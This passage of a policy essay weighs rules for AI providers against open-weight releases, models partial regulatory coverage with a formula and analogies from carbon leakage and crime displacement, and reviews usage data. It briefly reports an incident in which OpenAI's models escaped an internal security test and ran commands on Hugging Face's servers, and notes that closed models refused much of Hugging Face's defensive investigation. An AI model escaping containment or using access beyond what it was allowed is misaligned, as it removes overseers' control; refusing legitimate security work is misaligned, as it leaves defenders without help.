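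The Just Security proposal focuses more on harms to users than on misuse by them. It cites Chinese models that repeat the Communist Party's account of history, and the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt touched on topics the Party considers sensitive. Restrictions on American businesses could reduce those harms. They would do little about hacking or biological weapons because, as Amodei points out, such attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American companies. The proposal opposes a rushed ban, which, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

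### Safer American open-weight models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes subsidies instead of prohibitions. Hedlin argues that if the United States stopped publishing weights, people who want cheap models they can modify would use Chinese ones. The paper therefore recommends that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set performance and safety standards. It also recommends that some federal agencies prefer those models to closed ones, and that the leading closed-model companies consider selling American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

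This would help users who would be happy with a safer model but choose a Chinese one because it is cheaper. Someone determined to misuse a model could still download one with weaker safeguards. Preventing that would require Chinese developers to adopt better safeguards too. Hedlin hopes the United States will share its methods with them, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

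### Developers in other countries

A national rule on releasing weights doesn't cover releases in other countries. The most capable open-weight models in 2026 are mostly Chinese, and an American law can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing. Such a law might only hold back American developers while attackers download Chinese models.

MacCarthy replies that safety testing should be a condition of access to the American market for every model, whatever its origin. That would give Washington some leverage over a company like Moonshot, which evidently hopes to earn money from large hosts, since its licence for K3 requires them to sign an agreement with it. A developer that wants no American revenue would lose nothing by skipping the tests.

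Amodei and Hedlin both think an agreement with China is possible. Amodei argues that preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too. Hedlin argues that the two governments would more easily accept common standards if both had strong open-weight developers, because each would be giving up something comparable. In September, the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

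In October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, which is close to the policy that follows from the weakest-link argument. But technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that open-source releases would get automatic licences. Beijing would have a procedure for controlling open releases, but for now it plans to approve them. Even if it later agreed with Washington to refuse some, the agreement wouldn't bind Mistral, the leading French developer, which is strongly committed to publishing weights.

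## The view that policy should target misuse and strengthen defences instead of limiting access

Some people accept that users can get around controls on commercial providers and that no government can stop every foreign developer from publishing weights. They conclude that policy should do less to limit who can use AI and more to make attacks fail. If the bank stops the payment, a fraudulent email does no damage, whether Claude, a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 or a person wrote it. Some who hold this view still want providers to police their own APIs.

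### What open weights add to existing dangers

A model's explanation of how to attack a company adds no risk if the attacker could have found the same explanation with a web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating the added risk, or marginal risk, of open-weight models. Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, shows how the steps work.

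The analyst first identifies who would attack, with what resources, and how. The attacker might be a criminal with little skill who uses a downloaded model to write personalised emails asking a company's accounts staff to pay an invoice into a new account. The second step is to estimate how much of this fraud would happen without open-weight models, since criminals wrote convincing emails long before such models existed. The third is to examine existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments.

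In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk. An open model that writes good phishing emails cheaply adds little risk if filters catch those emails as easily as ones written by people, or if a closed model would have written them too. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about disinformation, where spreading posts through fake accounts probably costs more than writing them. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could deal with any added risk, perhaps by using AI to improve their filters. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer, for example that filters will keep up as models improve.

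Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of phishing described the threat clearly but barely examined how well existing defences worked, and gave no evidence that open-weight models could get past them. The study therefore didn't show that open weights made phishing worse or that they were harmless. People on both sides sometimes forget that a risk can be large even when evidence for it is missing.

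Later researchers have tried to fill the gap with quantitative estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that estimates the risk from several kinds of attack, including phishing, first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully. The difference is the risk that AI adds. Researchers would also have to compare open-weight models with closed ones to find out how much of that added risk comes from open weights.

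The framework can also show that a release is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images, because people could retrain them to depict a particular person and share the result with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models could run on a phone.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged in 2024 that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because it found no evidence that criminals had used them successfully for this. It also assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Both points need rechecking now that the best models can find and exploit flaws that experts missed for decades. The paper's risk framework also leaves out AI takeover and unforeseen dangers, and provides no way to weigh a release's benefits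 against its risks.

### What people do when they lose access

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can make AI use harder to supervise. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to open-weight models to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers not bound by Western rules. The paper's evidence covers chip smuggling and office workers' use of banned chatbots, not criminals switching models.

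This argument is more convincing for some users than for others. A hospital that uses an open-weight model through a reputable host might move to a less careful host abroad if its government banned the model, and regulators would then know less about the hospital's use. But people who already run models on their own machines have no provider watching them, so a restriction could hardly make their use less visible.

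Gomes thinks governments could reduce the problem by offering an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Gomes would prefer to keep weights available and build controls into the chips that run them. These chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and regularly report their compliance with the rules. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, overseen by an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites.

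These controls would still restrict access substantially, since a model that runs only on approved machines is much less open than Kimi K3. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without these controls would stay in use for years, that governments could use the controls to suppress research or commercial rivals, and that restricting access can reduce real risks from extremely capable models.

The argument that open-weight models give countries more independence doesn't depend on how criminals behave. According to 2024 research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the specialised chips AI needs. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can adapt a smaller open-weight one and run it on ordinary servers without sending their citizens' data abroad. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because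 of an American order. A government with its own copy of an open-weight model wouldn't lose access that way.

Some users also want independence from the developer's rules. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found that some users saw the ability to remove safeguards as a benefit because they didn't want a company deciding what they could ask. The study also cites earlier research showing that even the most open models are inaccessible to people without data-centre computing power. A country that downloads K3 but has to rent American chips to run it therefore gains only part of the independence it wanted.

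### The industry letter

These arguments moved from academic papers to Washington in July 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter opposing restrictions. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text.

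The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They want the government to give researchers and new companies more access to computing power and to base protections on demonstrated harms. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but say that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models means a single failure could do great damage.

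Keeping a model's weights private doesn't make the model safe. Stout (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers after exploiting several previously unknown software flaws. But the incident gives no reason to think that publishing the weights would have been safer, because anyone could then have run the same models.

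In Anthropic's reply, Amodei agreed with the letter on competition and customer control but disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Most participants in this argument have money at stake. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model developers among the first signatories all published weights already, and that Nvidia had released an open-weight model in June. Nvidia also sells the chips used to run such models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out. Even the marginal-risk framework has co-authors from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, although many of the others work at universities.

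Anthropic, the best-known company not to sign, sells closed models at premium prices, which cheap open-weight models threaten. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, yet Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both signed within days, so a company's main product doesn't reliably predict its position.

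OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued earlier that month that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. Stout, who takes a law-and-economics approach, replies that Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, and that companies made money from what they built on it. Stout argues that free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best closed ones, and considers it ordinary competition if customers switch. Kapoor and colleagues were more cautious, writing in 2024 that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented.

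Stout opposes bans on open weights but wants providers to police their APIs. In law and economics, the "least-cost avoider" is whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. For misuse through an API, that is often the provider, which can see how customers pay, whether they disguise their connection and what they ask. Stout's main example is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic, the only party in a position to notice early, reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

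No provider can see what people do with a self-hosted model, so the least-cost avoider of its misuse has to be someone else. For a fraudulent invoice it may be the bank, and for an engineered virus it may be the company that sells the DNA.

### Defending the targets

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists defences that work regardless of which model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone who has learned from an unrestricted model how to build a virus would still need the DNA. Screening orders is also a form of access control, but it limits access to a physical product, which is much harder to copy than a file.

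Screening does little to stop the kind of attack Amodei fears, in which someone makes a virus from widely available materials without placing a suspicious order. Governments would then have to rely on early detection, quarantine and stockpiles of vaccines and medical equipment, which limit a pandemic after it has begun.

Organisations can defend against hackers by repairing known flaws, requiring a second proof of identity at login and dividing their networks so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. Backups kept offline let a victim restore its systems without paying a ransom. A bank can reduce fraud by phoning a customer before it sends a large payment to a new account. None of these measures requires anyone to know whether the attacker used AI, but they work only where organisations adopt them, and attackers may move faster than organisations do.

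Supporters of this approach would also punish people who misuse AI. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop the spread of image models that could run on a laptop. They thought authorities could still act against versions designed to make sexual images of real people, and against people who distributed the images, but they doubted that new laws would work well on anonymous or encrypted services. Punishment comes after the harm, so it is a better response to fraud than to a pandemic.

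A third part of the programme is to spread defensive tools widely. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, but that free models running on those devices could look for phishing messages and signs of intrusion. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has open-sourced the security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge. Nvidia and other companies have formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to fix and disclose software flaws using open technology (Nvidia, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*).

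Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights. Closed models had refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions for qualifying security professionals, but using its models still means sending such data to an outside company.

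There is much less evidence that defending targets could replace limits on access. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well most defensive measures work against AI-assisted harm, and treated them as an addition to safeguards on models. These measures are also hard to fund, because the benefits are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for them. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting society's systems totalled up to £4 million, while OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone involved pledges of $500 billion.

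### Risk that rises by small steps

If each new open-weight model only has to be about as safe as the last one, the total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose criminals using AI carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and a government allows any release that would increase that number by no more than 5%. If twenty models in a row each add 4%, the government will allow them all, and attacks will rise to 219 a year.

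*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Competition makes this problem worse because, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found, some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. A company could then justify a risky release by citing a competitor that had justified its own release in the same way.

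One reply is to keep the comparison but change the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers have not consistently specified which they use. Against the pre-AI baseline, the twentieth model in the example would be part of a rise of at least 119%, which a government could hardly miss. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older technology as well as with closed models, so their framework doesn't require the post-AI baseline.

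Counting harm in absolute numbers also helps. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks means far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. A percentage limit that is acceptable for a rare crime might permit thousands of extra victims of a common one.

A fixed baseline isn't enough for a developer deciding whether to release the twentieth model. Withholding it would prevent only about eight attacks a year, because the first nineteen would still be available. This is why comparing a release with the latest existing models remains useful, and why GovAI considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure despite criticising how some companies apply it. A fixed baseline is still needed to judge whether the total risk from all the models has become unacceptable.

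Better defences can reduce that total even after all twenty models are public. If banks and email services stopped half of the attacks, the number would fall from 219 to about 110, whichever models the criminals used. For a danger with no comparable defence, such as a virus made from ordinary materials, the government would have to act before one of the earlier releases. It would need measurements, but Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such a baseline.

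## How to calculate what partial coverage achieves

People who agree that rules for commercial providers leave a gap can still disagree about how much the rules achieve, because they assume different numbers. The formula below makes those numbers explicit. It is a simple illustration, not a published model, and its examples use made-up values.

### From a gap to a percentage

Suppose that if AI providers were unregulated, criminals would use AI to steal $100 million a year from a country's businesses. The country then passes a law requiring providers to check customers' identities and block requests for help with fraud.

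The providers that the law governs would have served the criminals behind $60 million of the thefts. The harm-weighted share, *a*, is that amount as a fraction of the expected harm, which here is 0.6. The law stops the criminals behind 70% of the $60 million, or $42 million, so *b* is 0.7. Half of the stopped criminals, measured by what they would have stolen, switch to an open-weight model that the law doesn't cover, so *d* is 0.5. That model is less capable or harder to set up, and they steal only 60% as much as they would have with the governed one, so *e* is 0.6. They still steal $12.6 million (42 × 0.5 × 0.6), so the law prevents $29.4 million in thefts.

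The law might also cause harm elsewhere, for example if providers refuse to help people who are defending a network. Call this added harm *g*. With the total expected harm before the law set to 1, the fall in harm is

$$\text{reduction} = a \times b \times (1 - d \times e) - g$$

The table shows three cases in which *g* is zero.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *d* | *e* | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
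| Half switch, to a weaker model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 29% |
| The same, but governed providers carry less of the harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Nearly all switch, to a model almost as good | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 6% |

The law can't prevent more than *a* × *b*, which is 42% of the harm in the top row. Switching reduces that figure a lot only if many people switch to a good substitute. If 90% switched to the weaker model, harm would still fall by 19%, and if half switched to the better one, it would fall by 22%.

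The law can increase total harm in two ways. First, *g* can exceed the other terms combined. This would require the law to create new harm equal to more than 29% of the original total in the top row, but just over 6% in the bottom row. Second, *d* × *e* can exceed 1. Since *d* can't be more than 1, the open-weight model would have to be more useful to criminals than the governed one, perhaps because someone has removed its refusals or it leaves no records for the police. If half of the criminals switched, those who switched would have to steal more than twice as much as before. If 90% switched and stole 20% more, harm would rise by about 3%.

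### What each view disputes

Supporters of provider rules expect *d* to be low for casual misusers, and *e* to be low while open-weight models trail closed ones. Dangers that arise inside the leading companies need a separate calculation. When a company's own AI agents break out of a test, there is no customer who could switch to another model, so *d* is close to 0. If the law covers the companies with the strongest models, *a* is close to 1.

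People who want to govern the release of weights think *d* and *e* are both close to 1 for the worst harms, as in the bottom row of the table. They propose duties on hosts, which would raise *a*, and withholding the most dangerous weights, which would lower *e*.

People who would rather target misuse and strengthen defences question how large the original harm is. If AI adds little to fraud that criminals would commit anyway, 29% of the added harm may not be much money. Better defences also leave less harm for provider rules to prevent. If banks blocked half of the fraudulent payments, the $100 million would fall to $50 million and the same law would save $14.7 million. Some of them also expect a large *g*. Gomes, for example, thinks restrictions push people towards tools that are harder to supervise.

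### Why a share of tokens is not a share of harm

Statistics on AI use usually count tokens or users, but *a* is a share of harm. Suppose governed providers handle 90% of all tokens, and tokens processed elsewhere cause ten times as much harm on average. For every 90 units of harm that pass through governed providers, 100 units occur elsewhere, so *a* is 90 ÷ 190, or 47%. It could also be higher than the token share if most self-hosted models did harmless work in hospitals and offices.

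Police researchers face a similar problem when they count crimes. A policing programme might prevent many thefts but few assaults, and a simple count would treat a theft and an assault as equal. Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, estimates the effect on each type of crime separately, then combines the results using weights for harm. AI misuse needs the same treatment, because fraudsters may use quite different providers from someone planning a biological attack. A single average for *a* would mostly reflect whichever harm has the largest total, and could be badly wrong for the others.

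The formula also requires *a* to be the share from before the law takes effect. In the top row of the table, the law leaves $70.6 million of theft, $18 million of it on governed services. An analyst who looked only at thefts after the law took effect would find that governed providers accounted for about 25% of the harm, and might conclude that the law had never covered much. Many providers already block some misuse voluntarily, so current data may have the same problem.

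### Age checks on adult websites

Age-verification laws for pornography websites are a recent case where researchers could measure all the main quantities. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed such laws. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from most of these states, while its main competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 people and compared states where Pornhub had blocked visitors with states where it hadn't.

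Before the restrictions, the sites that later complied had 51% of the time people spent on the top 25 adult sites. The restrictions cut time on those sites by 41%, and the rest continued because people used virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. Half of the lost time moved to sites that didn't comply. If an hour counts the same on every site, the formula gives 0.51 × 0.41 × 0.5, or about 10%, which is the fall that Brown and colleagues measured. This doesn't test the formula, since the inputs come from the same data, but it shows how much each gap weakened the laws. Of every 100 hours, about 50 were on sites that never complied, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to another site and 10 stopped altogether. Switching between sites was the smallest of the three losses, though it gets most of the attention in arguments about open weights. For an AI provider, the equivalent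 of a VPN would be a false account or a prompt that gets round the filters.

The choice of measure made a large difference. Time on Pornhub alone fell by 54%, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would have greatly overestimated the effect. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, which used Google search data, found that searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% while searches for a non-compliant one rose by 48%. These two percentages have different bases, and one search can lead to a minute of browsing or an hour, so they don't show that displacement was almost complete.

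Brown and colleagues' panel included only adults who had agreed to tracking, and it missed private browsing. Someone looking for pornography also has different motives from someone planning a fraud, so these percentages are not estimates for AI misuse.

### Leakage and displacement

Economists have studied partial regulation most thoroughly in climate policy. When one region charges companies for their carbon emissions, some production may move to factories elsewhere that don't pay. The leakage rate is the resulting increase in others' emissions divided by the regulated companies' emission cuts. At 100%, the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above that it increases them.

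Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, splits this rate into three parts. Two of them correspond to terms in the formula for AI. They are how dirty the unregulated companies are relative to the regulated ones (*e*) and how much of the regulated companies' lost output the unregulated companies replace (*d*). If regulated companies can cut emissions only by producing less, the leakage rate is the product of these two, as in the formula for AI.

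The remaining part corrects that formula, because a regulated steel mill can also cut emissions by installing cleaner equipment, without any output moving elsewhere. Ritz estimated that leakage from European steel would be around 75% without such improvements, but could be as low as 25–30% if mills cut their emissions per tonne by nearly 20%.

An AI provider might similarly reduce the harm done by misusers it doesn't stop. For example, it might notice a fraud in progress and warn the bank while the criminal carries on using the service. If *c* is the fraction by which the rules reduce harm from misusers who stay, the formula becomes

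$$\text{reduction} = a \times \left[\,b\,(1 - d \times e) + (1-b)\,c\,\right] - g$$

With *c* at 0.2, harm falls by 33% instead of 29% in the top row of the table, and by 10% instead of 6% in the bottom row. This kind of control matters most when nearly everyone who is refused would switch.

Climate research also shows that *a* and *d* depend on each other. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) combined 25 modelling studies, whose leakage estimates ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the estimated rate by about 4.7 percentage points, because production had fewer places to go. The paper also discusses a 2015 study by Paroussos and colleagues, in which leakage through trade fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's efforts.

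If the same is true of AI, covering more providers helps in two ways. Suppose a law that covers only model developers has an *a* of 0.4 and a *d* of 0.8, with *b* and *e* as in the top row. It would reduce harm by 15%. Extending it to third-party hosts might raise *a* to 0.6, which alone would increase the reduction in harm to 22%. If the extension also lowered *d* to 0.5, because misusers would have to run models themselves, the reduction would be 29%.

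Measured carbon leakage is often lower than modeled estimates. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors from 2000 to 2020. It finds a median leakage rate of about 3% and an average of 14%, with much higher rates in industries such as basic metals. This is only weak reassurance about AI, since downloading a model is much faster and cheaper than moving steel production.

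Criminologists use the weighted displacement quotient to measure whether crime moves when the police concentrate on one area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's formula divides the change in a neighbouring area by the change in the targeted area, after adjusting both for the trend in a comparison area. Suppose burglaries in the targeted area fall from 100 to 60 and those next door rise from 100 to 120, while the comparison area stays at 100. The quotient is 0.2 ÷ −0.4, or −0.5, which means that the increase next door offset half of the reduction in the targeted area. Without the minus sign, the quotient is equivalent to *d* × *e*.

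Evaluations have usually found that only some crime moves, if any. Crime in nearby areas falls about as often as it rises, perhaps because offenders overestimate how far the police operation extends. A similar effect from AI rules would make *g* negative. But most of this research is about burglary and street crime, where offenders have to travel somewhere unfamiliar to find a new target, whereas people can look for another AI model from home.

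### When one success is enough

For an engineered pandemic, the chance that anyone succeeds at all may matter more than the sum of the harm. The earlier example of ten attackers relied on a simple formula for that chance. If *n* people each make one attempt, and each attempt independently has a chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Here 1 − *q* is the chance that a single attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. The table shows what happens if a rule halves the number of attempts.

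| Chance of success per attempt | *P* with 100 attempts | *P* with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 99% | 92% |

The weakest-link argument therefore fails in the top row, where halving the attempts roughly halves the risk, and is strongest in the bottom row. In the extreme case Sotos (2017) describes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, one person is certain to succeed, so the overall risk is 100% whatever everyone else does. If that person would use an open-weight model, rules for API providers can't lower *P*.

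Even in the bottom row, the expected number of successes falls from 5 to 2.5. If each success caused a separate epidemic of similar size, expected deaths would fall by half. The small change in *P* is the right measure only if the first success does nearly all the damage, as in Sotos's model, where it ends civilisation.

Rules that let some people switch have a smaller effect than halving the attempts. Suppose the values in the top row of the earlier table apply to 100 would-be attackers, and *e* is now the chance of success after switching, relative to the original chance. The rules block 42 people, of whom 21 give up and 21 switch, keeping 60% of their original chance. *P* falls from 63% to 51% if the original chance was 1%, but only from 99% to 97% if it was 5%.

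All of these results assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, but attackers who use the same model may all depend on whether its advice works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the advice is good enough to give each attacker a 5% chance of success, and an 80% chance that it is useless. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but *P* for 100 attempts is 20% instead of 63%, and halving the attempts lowers it only to 18%. Most of the risk then depends on whether the advice works, which favours testing the model before release over reducing the number of people who use it.

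The same calculation applies to developers deciding whether to publish weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several well-meaning people who each judge whether to do something that is in fact harmful, and it happens if any one of them misjudges it. In one of the paper's examples, each person has about a 16% chance of making the mistake, so with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If four developers each had the same chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous model, and a national law prevented two of them from doing so, the chance of publication would fall to about 29%. Stopping some developers therefore helps even if the law can't reach them all.

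### When people respond to the rules

The formula treats its quantities as fixed, but companies may change their behaviour when the law changes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share revenue that rises with its safety.

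An example using the simplest version of their model shows how a rule can make a product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split evenly, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each then adds 1 unit. The product has a safety level of 2, and the developer makes a profit of 3. Now a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist has to reach 1.6 anyway. The developer's profit then rises to 3.2, while the product's safety falls to 1.6. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both companies can instead make the product safer than it would be with no regulation.

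Moonshot and a host such as Databricks have a similar relationship. If a law put duties only on hosts, Moonshot might spend less on building safeguards into the weights and leave hosts to add filters. Self-hosted copies would then be less safe, which would raise both *e* and *g*. This would happen only if Moonshot had been paying for safety because it brought in revenue, since otherwise Moonshot would have little spending to cut.

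A developer may also change what it releases. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) considers a law that penalises developers for being less open than it requires. If the penalty is too small relative to the openness required, the developer keeps its model fully closed and accepts the penalty. If the penalty and the requirement are both too high, it releases nothing. Either response would change how much use passes through an API, and therefore *a*.

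The formula also leaves out time. Sotos adds it to the many-actors calculation by counting attempts per year. If there are 100 attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about seven years. Halving the attempts extends this to about fourteen years, and the delay is most useful if defences improve in the meantime.

The effect of a rule can also wear off. In December 2022, police seized the websites of 48 large services that sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut the number of such attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. If attacks were spread evenly over the year, a 30% cut for six weeks would prevent about 3.5% of the year's attacks. More than half of the seized services came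 back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors than before. Rules for AI providers would stay in force longer than a police raid, but misusers would also have longer to find alternatives, so a value of *d* measured in the first few weeks would probably be too low.

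## How much AI use lies outside API-level control

The formula for partial coverage starts with *a*, the share of expected harm that passes through governed providers. Nobody has measured *a* for AI misuse. Even knowing how much AI use of any kind providers can't see would help, but nobody has measured that either, because people don't have to report running models on their own machines.

Researchers count things that are easy to observe, such as downloads, requests through online marketplaces, and machines left open to the internet. Many of these figures measure how popular open-weight models are rather than how much AI use lies outside API-level control. For example, a request to Kimi K3 through Databricks counts as use of an open-weight model, but only self-hosting puts a request beyond API-level controls.

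### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open-weight language models using the download counts that Hugging Face publishes for models on its site. The report's main series, which groups the large developers by region, reached 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. The total for all the models is over 3 billion. About 75% of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or weights.

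A download in these figures is any request for a model's file, by a person or a program. A company's automated tests might fetch the same small model fifty times a day without anyone reading its output, adding 1,500 downloads a month. A hosting company can fetch a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The count therefore overstates the use of small models and understates the use of large ones.

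Some downloads aren't counted. People in China often use another hub, ModelScope, and cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models. Ollama, a free program that many people use to run models at home, fetches them from its own library by default. Part of the sixfold growth may come from a change in method, since Lambert and Brand filtered out unusual spikes only in the data up to July 2025.

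Other download counts differ widely. In the summer of 2026, an official at China's industry ministry announced that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion for Chinese models in March. Alibaba's Qwen models, by far the most downloaded, were adding about 150 million a month in February, so a few months of growth would explain only a small part of the difference. The ministry probably included more models, more hubs or both.

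Downloads show which models people want to have on their own machines, but not how many people then use them or for how long.

### Tokens that pass through a marketplace

OpenRouter lets software developers reach models from dozens of companies through a single API. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of customer spending.

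Much of the growth in tokens came from agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task and resend earlier instructions and files each time. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents made 21% of the requests on OpenRouter and used 79% of the tokens. A cheap model that processes a company's code all night therefore adds far more to the token count than a person who asks ten questions about growing a pathogen.

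A few very popular models can also move the total. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one DeepSeek model handled 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28% fewer than the week before. That drop of about 30 trillion equals 12% of all the tokens OpenRouter handled in the last full week of November.

Vercel, an American cloud company, publishes similar figures for its AI Gateway, which business applications use to reach many models. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for under 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). They rose to 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026), then to 56% and 14% in August (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). In October, heise online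 (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of the gateway's tokens for the first time.

Customers pay more for models that can do harder work, so spending may be a better guide to serious use. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending in the uses where Vercel considers mistakes most serious, including coding agents. But a small share of spending could still include a lot of harm, because a fraudster can generate thousands of scam messages for very little money.

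Even the highest of these percentages includes almost no self-hosting. For June and July, Vercel's open-weight share counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when they serve their own models. The share therefore understates the popularity of open-weight models, because it leaves out Qwen and gpt-oss running on third-party servers. Every token in the 29% also went through a developer's own API, where the developer could have logged or refused the request. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its API from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, so Vercel counted K3 as open-weight for eleven days before anyone could download it.

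Requests on OpenRouter also pass through at least two companies, OpenRouter itself and whichever provider runs the model. The number of those providers grew from 78 to 131 during the year. A legislature could put duties on OpenRouter, the providers or both, if they are within its jurisdiction.

Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). But American law still applies to any American host that serves their models.

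### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

OpenRouter's figures get a lot of attention because few other companies publish anything comparable. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (February 2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at only 1–2%. The article gave no calculation, but later figures allow a rough check.

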